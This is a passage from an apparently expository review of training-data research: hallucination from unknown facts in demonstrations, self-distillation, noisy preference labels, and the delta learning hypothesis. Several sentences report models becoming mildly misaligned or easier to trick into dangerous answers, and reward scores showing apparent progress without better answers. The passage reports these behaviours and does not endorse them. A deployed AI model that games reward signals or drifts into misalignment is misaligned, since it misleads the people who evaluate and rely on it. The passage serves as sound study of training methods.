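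Later results partly agree. Li and colleagues found that 7,000 reasoning traces from one source worked about as well as 17,000, but some skills seem to need more examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base model of Qwen3-4B on 3,468 answers written by volunteers and other contributors to the Open Assistant project, and separately on the much larger Tülu 3 set. On a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 57.5% after training on the smaller set and 71.7% after training on the larger one. The two sets differ in both size and content, so the gap doesn't show the effect of either alone.

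LIMA shows that a small set of good demonstrations can be enough. The corruption experiments suggest that a few flaws often don't spoil a large set, which is consistent with LIMA's result. Fine-tuning also appears to teach more than style, since the facts in the demonstrations matter even when they are all true.

### Facts that the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of correct demonstrations with different shares of unknown facts.

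The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them it began to get other questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula described its accuracy on new questions well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Unknown facts therefore did harm only once the model had learned them, and each then lowered accuracy about as much as a learned known fact raised it. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at the best moment. When the model trained on only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best moment to 25.8% after 50 passes through the set.

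Fine-tuning on facts that the model sometimes got right led to higher accuracy (43.6%) than fine-tuning on facts that it always got right (40.5%). This is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only style, since the style was the same in both sets.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of the harm from long training. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36%. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer is sufficiently worse than no answer.

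Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model is rewarded for stating things it has no basis for, and learns to do so elsewhere. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts overwrite old ones. When they trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other facts the models had known fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model invented facts about places. The model began to make mistakes about real cities when the invented places had realistic names, but it forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. If the model had learned a general habit of making things up, that habit should have appeared in both cases.

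This is good evidence about how a model loses facts it once learned, but it does not explain why a model invents facts it never learned. Becker and colleagues studied that problem in ordinary written answers. They split the Open Assistant answers into separate claims and tested the base model with five differently worded questions about each claim that depended on outside knowledge. The model could reliably recall 79.4% of these claims, so about a fifth of what the contributors' answers would train it to assert was information it could not reliably recall.

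Another model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims. When the fine-tuned model was asked to write short biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model also became more cautious. It refused to write about 252 of the people, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half.

A more tightly controlled version of the experiment kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of known claims. In the biographies, 39.1% of claims were supported when none of the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 51.8% when all were. Removing half the unknown claims had almost no effect. This result comes from one small model and one dataset, but if it holds for other models, occasional checks on an annotator's facts won't help much.

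Annotators can do little about this alone. A careful annotator who looks up an obscure date and adds it to an answer improves the answer for readers but may make it worse for training. A style guide can't list which dates the model has already learned, and a larger model will have learned more of them.

The problem doesn't arise when the prompt contains the facts. Becker and colleagues counted only claims that the model had to supply from memory, and a summary of Tom's email doesn't require any such claims.

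### Answers in an unfamiliar style

A correct answer can also be poor training data because of how it is written. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two open models on sets of up to 1,000 answers written by people, by GPT-4 or by Claude 3.5. Mistral-7B scored 41.3% on school word problems before any training, 43.4% after training on the human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's.

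Human answers could also damage other skills. Mistral's score on the word problems fell to 25.8% after it was trained on human explanations of common-sense questions, but rose to 46.2% after it was trained on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. The advantage of GPT-4's answers was less general for Llama2-13B, which gained almost nothing from them on either programming test.

Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity, which they measure with perplexity, a number that is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For both models, the human answers had much higher perplexity than the machine-written ones. To test whether GPT-4's answers worked better because they explained more, they had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step in the human style. The expanded solutions were much longer than GPT-4's own answers but worked less well, with Mistral scoring 50.6%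 on the word problems. More detail therefore can't be the whole explanation, though GPT-4's answers may be clearer in ways that neither length nor perplexity captures.

Chandra and colleagues tried the reverse and had a model paraphrase correct human solutions without adding anything. Paraphrasing raised Gemma-2-9B's score on competition problems from 30% to 37%, higher than training on correct machine-written traces did. But perplexity under the base model fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, which makes it doubtful that familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, explains the improvement.

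*MixSD* (2026) proposes a plausible mechanism, which is that learning tokens to which the model assigns low probability takes larger changes than learning likely ones, and these changes disturb what it learned before. In a possibly related result, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless human-written data.

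Several methods from 2026 therefore keep the annotator's content but let the model supply the wording, an approach called self-distillation. In *RAFT* (2026), the model rewrites each reference answer in its own style, and a filter removes versions whose meaning has changed. Another method, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes to Shenfeld and colleagues, shows the demonstration to one copy of the model and trains a second copy, which can't see it, to answer as the first would. Kaplan and colleagues use a simpler version that adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. With the penalty, their models learned nearly as many new facts as without it, but lost about 2 points on old facts instead of 15.

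The model's own style is not always best. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the approaches in more than 1,200 training runs. Models learned most of the new tasks best through ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, but self-distillation usually caused less forgetting for the same amount of learning. A company may accept some forgetting to teach a narrow new skill, but probably not when adjusting a general assistant.

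Becker and colleagues tried a method that replaces human demonstrations for factual questions with the base model's own answers. The resulting model was no more factually accurate than one trained on the human answers, because the base model's answers contained invented facts.

### What "ideal" has to mean

The usual rule is that a demonstration should be an answer the developer wants repeated. It should also be an answer that the model being trained could have given, using what it knows and what the prompt contains. An answer that fails this second condition can be poor training data even if an expert would praise it.

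Different people have to check the two conditions. Annotators can judge whether an answer is right, clear and safe, but only the developer can test what the model knows, for example by questioning it about each claim, as Becker and colleagues did. If a claim fails that test, the developer can add a source to the prompt, leave the claim out, or replace it with an admission that the model doesn't know. The developer can also have the model reword the answer, but an annotator should then check the new version against the old, because rewording can change facts.

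Scattered mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes that annotators share, so a company with a limited budget for checking should look for faults that recur across annotators before paying to have each answer proofread a third time.

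## Experiments with wrong or inconsistent preference labels

To measure how much wrong comparisons matter, researchers usually swap the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs from a public dataset. They train models on versions of the dataset with increasing shares of swapped pairs, then test them on unaltered labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and presents it as a simulation of annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps resemble careless mistakes, but they don't reproduce conflicting priorities among annotators or a shared preference for long answers.

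### Reward models keep most of their accuracy

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on each dataset, starting from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs.

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model peaks at 70% accuracy, guessing would keep 71% of that peak. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, a modest loss, but keeping 79% would mean about 55%, which is close to chance. Thirteen of the 16 combinations kept more than 90%. The worst was Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from the AI developer Anthropic. The reward models also became less confident, which had some benefit. On one dataset, the average mismatch between a reward model's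 confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped different shares of the preference labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, using a model with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa) and one with 2 billion (Gemma). The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

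Other measures changed at much lower flip rates. The average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Wu suggests that even larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models are thin evidence for a trend. Gemma's figure is also odd because, under the flip-rate formula, the gap should halve by 25% flips at the latest if training reaches the best fit. A single pass through the data may not have been enough to reach it.

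With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model changed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy hardly changed, so roughly as many rankings must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two runs on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels may not account for all 11%.

The correlation between the scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. So random label errors can produce a systematic bias in the scores, probably because a reward model relies more on simple features when the labels carry less information about which answer is better.

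### The trained policy loses more

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a policy and got a less encouraging result. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from a small SFT model, grouped them into four pairs and labelled the pairs with a larger reward model, whose rankings they treated as correct. They corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the SFT model on the pairs with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's answer scored higher than the SFT model's.

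According to the paper's abstract, a 10-point increase in the percentage of noisy labels can lower win rate by 30 points. Drops of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise. Below 30% noise, each 10-point increase lowered win rate by less than 10 points. A policy trained with 45% of its labels wrong still beat the SFT model more than half the time, but one trained with 50% wrong was worse than the SFT model.

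In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on preference pairs, used it to pick the best of 20 answers from an SFT model, and compared the pick with the SFT model's default answer. In a separate test, they trained the SFT model on preference pairs with DPO. GPT-5 judged the results on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows win rates in percent for the ordinary losses.

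| Model and dataset | Best of 20, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | DPO, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

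Flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's performance by 5 to 9 points. In Wu's experiment, flipping the same share lowered ranking accuracy by 2.5 points. The datasets overlap, but the two numbers measure different things. Ranking accuracy counts a pair as correct whenever the chosen response gets the higher reward, no matter by how much, so it can stay high while the flips shrink the reward gap that drives policy training.

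The smaller gap can't fully explain the result, because picking the best of 20 answers depends only on the order of their scores, so the flips must have disturbed that order too. Small scoring errors matter more when a reward model has to find the best of 20 answers than when it has to separate the two answers in a test pair.

Wu ran a similar test with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, scoring the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The gain from picking fell from 0.335 on that model's scale to about zero when half the training labels were flipped, as expected from labels that carry no information. The reward model trained on flipped labels still gave its picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. Even a random scorer would do this, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only these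 scores will therefore see apparent progress even if the answers don't improve.

More data can make up for some of the noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels does not change the limit, but it affects how near a method gets to it. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the same square-root-of-a-logarithm curve fitted the results with and without noise.

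A logarithm grows slowly, so the labels lost to noise matter less in a large dataset. Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons, p is 1 and K isn't the limiting factor. By the earlier estimate, a 20% flip rate means that 2.8 times as many labels are needed for the same precision. Dividing the number of useful labels by 2.8 would lower this limit by about 4%, and dividing it by 25, as at a 40% flip rate, would lower it by about 13%. The measured losses in the table are larger in most cases, so this arithmetic shows why noise can be tolerable but doesn't predict how large the loss will be. It also covers only errors that leave the better answer more likely to win.

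### Where the errors fall

Wu also studied uneven errors by flipping 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. DeBERTa changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs after the small-gap flips and 23% after the large-gap flips.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. Labels on close calls carry little information, so reversing them should do little harm, while reversing every clear pair should train the reward model toward the opposite of what annotators most agree on. Gao and colleagues didn't find the pattern either. They compared random flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on close calls, and all three did similar harm at the same overall rate.

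Wu reversed every close call, which made those labels reliably wrong, while Gao and colleagues' errors left the better answer more likely to be chosen in each comparison. This difference might explain why reversing the close calls did damage, but not why reversing the clear pairs did so little harm. Someone should repeat the experiment on other data before a company moves its whole checking budget to close calls.

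Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors that were already in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged each pair's reward gap across the ten. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. The researchers then sorted the pairs by this average, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

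Reward models trained on the two groups with the most negative averages did worse than chance. Those trained on the next two groups, whose averages were near zero, performed at about chance. The remaining groups produced much better reward models. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two worst groups, those pairs became useful training data.

Some of this follows from how they chose the groups. A model trained on the pairs that most contradict the rest of a dataset will do badly on test labels from the same source. Some of these labels may also be reasonable minority views rather than errors. GPT-4's labels gave some outside support for treating them as errors. They matched only 16% of the original labels on the 500 most contradicted validation pairs, compared with 54% where the average was near zero and 96% on the 500 clearest pairs.

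Errors in the strength of a preference seem to do almost no harm. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on graded comparisons after moving some or all of the grades one step up or down. A shift could turn "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, but it never reversed which answer was preferred. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original grades, 82.9% with half of them shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted.

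Replacing grades with random ones lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% with a quarter of the grades replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all. The scale had seven grades, three for each answer and one for a tie, so only three in seven replacements reversed a preference. Replacing half the grades therefore reversed about 21% of the preferences and turned others into ties. Disagreement among annotators about what "significantly better" means is thus a much smaller problem than disagreement about which answer is better.

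### What correction methods assume

Developers can also change the training to allow for errors. In label smoothing, the simplest method, they treat every label as having the same small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

where p is the reward model's probability that the chosen response wins. This loss is lowest at p = 1 − α even if every label is right. Smoothing therefore stops a reward model from becoming overconfident, but it narrows the reward gaps further and can't restore those that errors have already narrowed. In the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, it changed the average best-of-20 win rate only from 75.5% to 75.7% for Llama and from 63.9% to 65.0% for Qwen.

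The corrected DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues does reverse the narrowing, but the developer has to supply the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that a poor estimate can leave the model worse off than the ordinary loss would. Their own loss for a pair with reward gap Δ is

−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = η / (1 − η)

and η is the assumed flip rate. Apart from a constant, this is the adjustment that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017 for people who sometimes answer at random, with the rate left for the developer to tune. The ordinary loss pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. The corrected loss pushes hardest on pairs that the model finds difficult to separate, and it almost ignores a label that the model strongly contradicts.

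With 40% of the labels flipped, the corrected loss raised Qwen's best-of-20 win rate on HH-RLHF from 43.9% to 58.2%. The corrected version of DPO raised the policy's win rate from 58.2% to 73.0%. Both methods also helped without any added flips, which suggests that the original labels contained errors.

Wang, Liu and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that every pair has one right answer, so any dissent is a mistake. They prove that, under this assumption, setting η too high does no harm in theory. But suppose that 80% of annotators prefer a frank answer and 20% prefer a gentler one, both for good reasons. Setting η to 0.2 would treat the whole minority as error, and the best-fitting gap would grow without limit. The loss would also ignore correct labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, such as an expert's objection to a plausible but wrong medical answer.

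Some 2026 methods allow the error rate to vary from one example to the next. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare each label with the reward model's predictions for texts of similar meaning, then drop a set share of the labels that fit worst. The best share to drop was roughly the true error rate, which a developer would have to estimate. On one safety dataset with artificially flipped labels, the method cut the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. It relies on correct labels agreeing with those on similar texts more often than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the errors resemble a real pattern.

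Their method uses labels on single answers instead of pairs, which affects their estimates of noise in public datasets. They estimate that 4% of labels are suspect in HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset, and 39% in HH-RLHF. They count 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have treated every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. Much of the 39% could therefore come from reading relative labels as absolute ones.

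*CleanRM* (2026) also works with single answers. It allows two error rates for each example, one for good answers marked bad and one for bad answers marked good, and uses a small set of clean labels to correct the rest. Separate rates are useful because annotators may, for instance, miss a subtle error in a bad answer more often than they invent one in a good answer.

Another option is to correct the labels themselves. Wang, Zheng and colleagues either reversed the most contradicted labels or smoothed them. Reinforcement learning was steadier with the resulting reward models, even without the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The policies improved clearly on harmful prompts and less on ordinary requests.

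Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combined this idea with human checking. A language model labelled all the pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores agreed with each label. They automatically reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most, sent the next most doubtful pairs to people, and repeated the process. The result matched full human labelling, though people labelled only 6–7% of the pairs.

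Xu and colleagues assume that the first labels are roughly right and that mistakes stand out. A preference for long answers throughout the first labels wouldn't stand out, because the reward model would learn it and its predictions would match those labels. They do ask people to check a sample of the labels that best match the model's predictions, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. The same weakness affects every method that evaluates labels by how well they fit the rest of the dataset.

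### When a label is worse than none

The aitrainer.work course tells annotators that an inconsistently applied label is worse than no label. Whether that is true depends on the kind of error and on whether "no label" means skipping preference training altogether or deleting only the suspect labels and training on the rest.

Preference training with random label errors is usually better than no preference training. Gao and colleagues' policies still improved on the SFT model with 45% of the labels wrong, and so did all four of Wang, Liu and colleagues' DPO policies with 40% flipped. The exception is the Qwen reward model trained with 40% of the labels flipped. Its picks won only 43.9% of the time, so a developer would have done better to use the default answer.

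Deleting labels helps only if the developer can tell which ones to delete. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. This did not help when labels were flipped at random, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of errors. When the errors fell mostly on close calls, the policy improved even though the filter had removed more than half the data. The course's claim holds for the removed pairs, because their labels did more harm than good on average. However, they measured how clearly one answer was better with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a real developer's filter would work less well. Very strict filtering also hurt, because too little data remained.

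The claim is most clearly true of labels that are wrong more often than right, such as those in the two worst groups that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found in HH-RLHF. Even there, reversing the labels worked better than deleting them. The claim is false for inconsistent grades of preference strength, as Afsharrad and colleagues showed with shifted grades.

None of these experiments reproduces the case the course most likely refers to, in which annotators apply a written criterion to some pairs and forget it on others. If they forget it at random but apply it more often than not, the labels should behave like labels with random errors, which are less useful than consistent ones but still worth keeping. If they forget it mainly when an answer is long or well written, the reward model can learn to ignore the criterion for such answers.

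A developer can test a suspect batch by training one reward model with it and one without, then comparing them on pairs labelled by trusted experts. The comparison should also include the answers each model picks from a large sample, because ranking accuracy may barely change even when those picks get worse.

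## Experiments that use the same responses as demonstrations and as pairs

Experiments with damaged demonstrations and experiments with flipped labels use different data, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of using them as demonstrations or as pairs. In a more direct test, researchers take one set of answer pairs, fine-tune a model on the better answer in each pair, and separately train the same model to prefer that answer to the worse one. Nearly all such tests use DPO for the preference training. DPO trains the policy directly, so these tests give only indirect evidence about training a separate reward model.

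### Weak answers used both ways

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from UltraFeedback, a public set of model-written responses that GPT-4 had scored. They removed the responses of every model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, so the remaining chosen responses came from models weaker than the two they planned to train, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

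The 8B model averaged 63.9 on eight standard benchmarks before training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered this average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model started at 57.8, fell to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. The difference was largest on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. The 8B model scored 78.2 on it before training, 59.9 after SFT and 81.1 after DPO.

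SFT harmed the model much more than DPO helped it, and the training settings may explain part of this difference. Geng and colleagues tried higher learning rates for SFT than for DPO, so SFT may have moved the model further from its starting point. DPO also trained on the rejected responses.

A second experiment shows that the direction of the preference matters too. The researchers trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so it never saw an answer better than it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels, and to 62.7 when they used the model's own answers as demonstrations. These differences are small, but generic effects of DPO can't explain why the order of the same pairs determined whether the score rose or fell.

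Geng and colleagues call their explanation the delta learning hypothesis. They propose that the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes.

### Three headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues ran a test using a feature that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They collected answers with exact numbers of headings and treated more headings as better. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on these answers in several ways and counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

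| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two began turning almost every word into a heading, although no answer in its training data had more than three. Every label was correct under the stated criterion, but relative labels don't specify how many headings are enough.

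The last row supports the rule. Both answers in those pairs had fewer headings than the model normally wrote. Training on the pairs hardly changed how many headings the model wrote, whereas SFT on three-heading answers reduced the number. A feature that both answers share, like the wrong deadline in answers A and B, seems to cancel out, as expected from the mathematics of the loss.

SFT didn't simply copy its demonstrations either. A model fine-tuned on answers with nine headings overshot that target and wrote nearly 25.

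### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each classifier can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per input feature, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its arrow points to the correct direction. Two teachers label the data. Training moves the student's arrow towards the better teacher's and away from the worse teacher's. With the right amount of training, the student improves if

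(c − r)(1 − s²) > s · E

Here c, r and s measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student align with the correct direction, where 1 is a perfect match. E measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors.

The left side is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers, however weak both are, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is the harm done when training reinforces mistakes the student already makes. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so E is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

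Real teachers aren't randomly drawn, because language models learn from much the same text and probably share many errors. In this example, a modest overlap cancels the benefit. If the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the condition fails once the better teacher's errors have a similarity of about 0.25 to the student's, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

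Training must also stop in time. If it continued indefinitely, the student's arrow would eventually point along the difference between the two teachers. When the teachers' errors are unrelated, that direction is only about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. The theorem therefore shows that delta learning is possible, but not that it will work for a given pair of language models.

### Cheap pairs against expensive ones

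Geng and colleagues tested the idea at full scale by rebuilding the preference data for Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer 271,000 prompts, and then had GPT-4o score the answers. The scoring cost about $10,000. Geng's team kept the prompts and the starting model, an 8B model already trained with SFT. They took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one in the same family, without judging any of the answers. The table shows averages on 11 benchmarks.

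| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset did about as well as the original. Its 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that it is better, since both teams kept the best of several training runs. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the cheap pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' data.

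However, a model that is weaker on average can be stronger on a particular task. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, while the model being trained scored 31.2. IFEval is a cleaner case because both Qwen models scored lower (64.0 and 44.2) than the 8B model did before training (71.3). Training on their answers raised the 8B model's score to 78.6.

Always preferring the larger model's answer produces some wrong labels. The rule's labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from model size alone. This fits the finding that preference training still works with a moderate share of scattered errors, although GPT-4o's labels contain errors too.

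*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in mathematical reasoning. SFT on a 7B model's answers made Nemotron-8B worse. Training it with DPO to prefer those answers to a 3B model's improved it about as much as DPO on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

Lee and colleagues also paired correct and incorrect answers from a single model in all four possible combinations. Nemotron-8B's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% after it, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But they didn't test pairs in which the chosen response had the worse reasoning, so some of the gain may come from DPO training itself.

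### Where delta learning stops working

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, and had GPT-4o grade a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average difference in grade between the paired models up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The main exception was the dataset whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, which helped less than expected from its difference in grade. The 1.5B model was the only one used for chosen responses that was much weaker than the model being trained.

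Training on very strong answers could also do harm. The 8B model got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. During training, it became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and answers from stronger models helped more. The 72B model's answers were therefore the best demonstrations in the experiment, but they made harmful pairs when the rejected responses were nearly as good.

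A model can also learn an unwanted difference from the pairs. The 8B model trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's became easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and its average on three tests of resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is itself easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B, so Geng and colleagues suggest that the 8B model learned this weakness from the pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama 3B and 1B pairs also lowered the average, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B is harder to trick than Llama 1B. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, which suggests that the shared prompts contributed to the drop.

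### What else separates the two answers

A preference label applies to every difference between two answers, including those unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this makes a single pair of models a poor source of data. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, someone who looked only for bullet points could guess the label correctly 75% of the time. More data from the same two models wouldn't weaken this shortcut.

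In their experiments, preferring a larger model's answers to a smaller one's did much worse than using a judge to rank answers from many models. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average from the judged data and lost 0.1 from the datasets built from a single pair of models. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the chosen responses in the judged data were longer in 55%. The OLMo pairs had no such length difference and still gave poor results. On school mathematics problems, however, formatting alone distinguished chosen from rejected responses fairly well for one OLMo pair and perfectly for another pair of models.

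Curci and colleagues didn't remove these differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. Drawing answers from nine models instead of two, without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models they trained, but the results were still well below those from judged data.

This conflicts with the success of the Tülu experiment, and the reason isn't clear. One possibility is that Geng and colleagues' rejected responses were slightly longer on average than their chosen ones, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Those pairs would have usefully taught the model not to ramble, whereas Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit. Geng and colleagues also tuned the amount of data and chose the best of five runs.

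*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to a 3B model's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering test. It also reports that, on reasoning tasks where checking against known answers could separate the two responses, labels that favored the larger model's answer were right only about two-thirds of the time.

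The Allen Institute for AI nonetheless used delta learning for its own models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, alongside pairs that a GPT model judged. According to Curci and colleagues, the developers found that the two kinds of pairs complemented each other. Because Qwen3 32B is a strong model, this supports using a large gap between chosen and rejected responses, but not using weak chosen responses.

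The same risk applies to human data. If a company always pairs an expert's answer with a model's and marks the expert's as better, the reward model can learn to recognise the expert's habits of layout and phrasing. Drawing both answers from a varied pool and having someone compare them makes this less likely.

### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained the same 8B starting model but appeared to reach the opposite conclusion, that the absolute quality of the chosen response matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied which responses they paired. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses to open-ended requests.

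The model scored 12.7 without preference training and 36.5 after training on pairs with the best answer as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Using the second-best answer as the rejected response lowered the score only to 33.6, but using the second-worst answer as the chosen response lowered it to 25.8.

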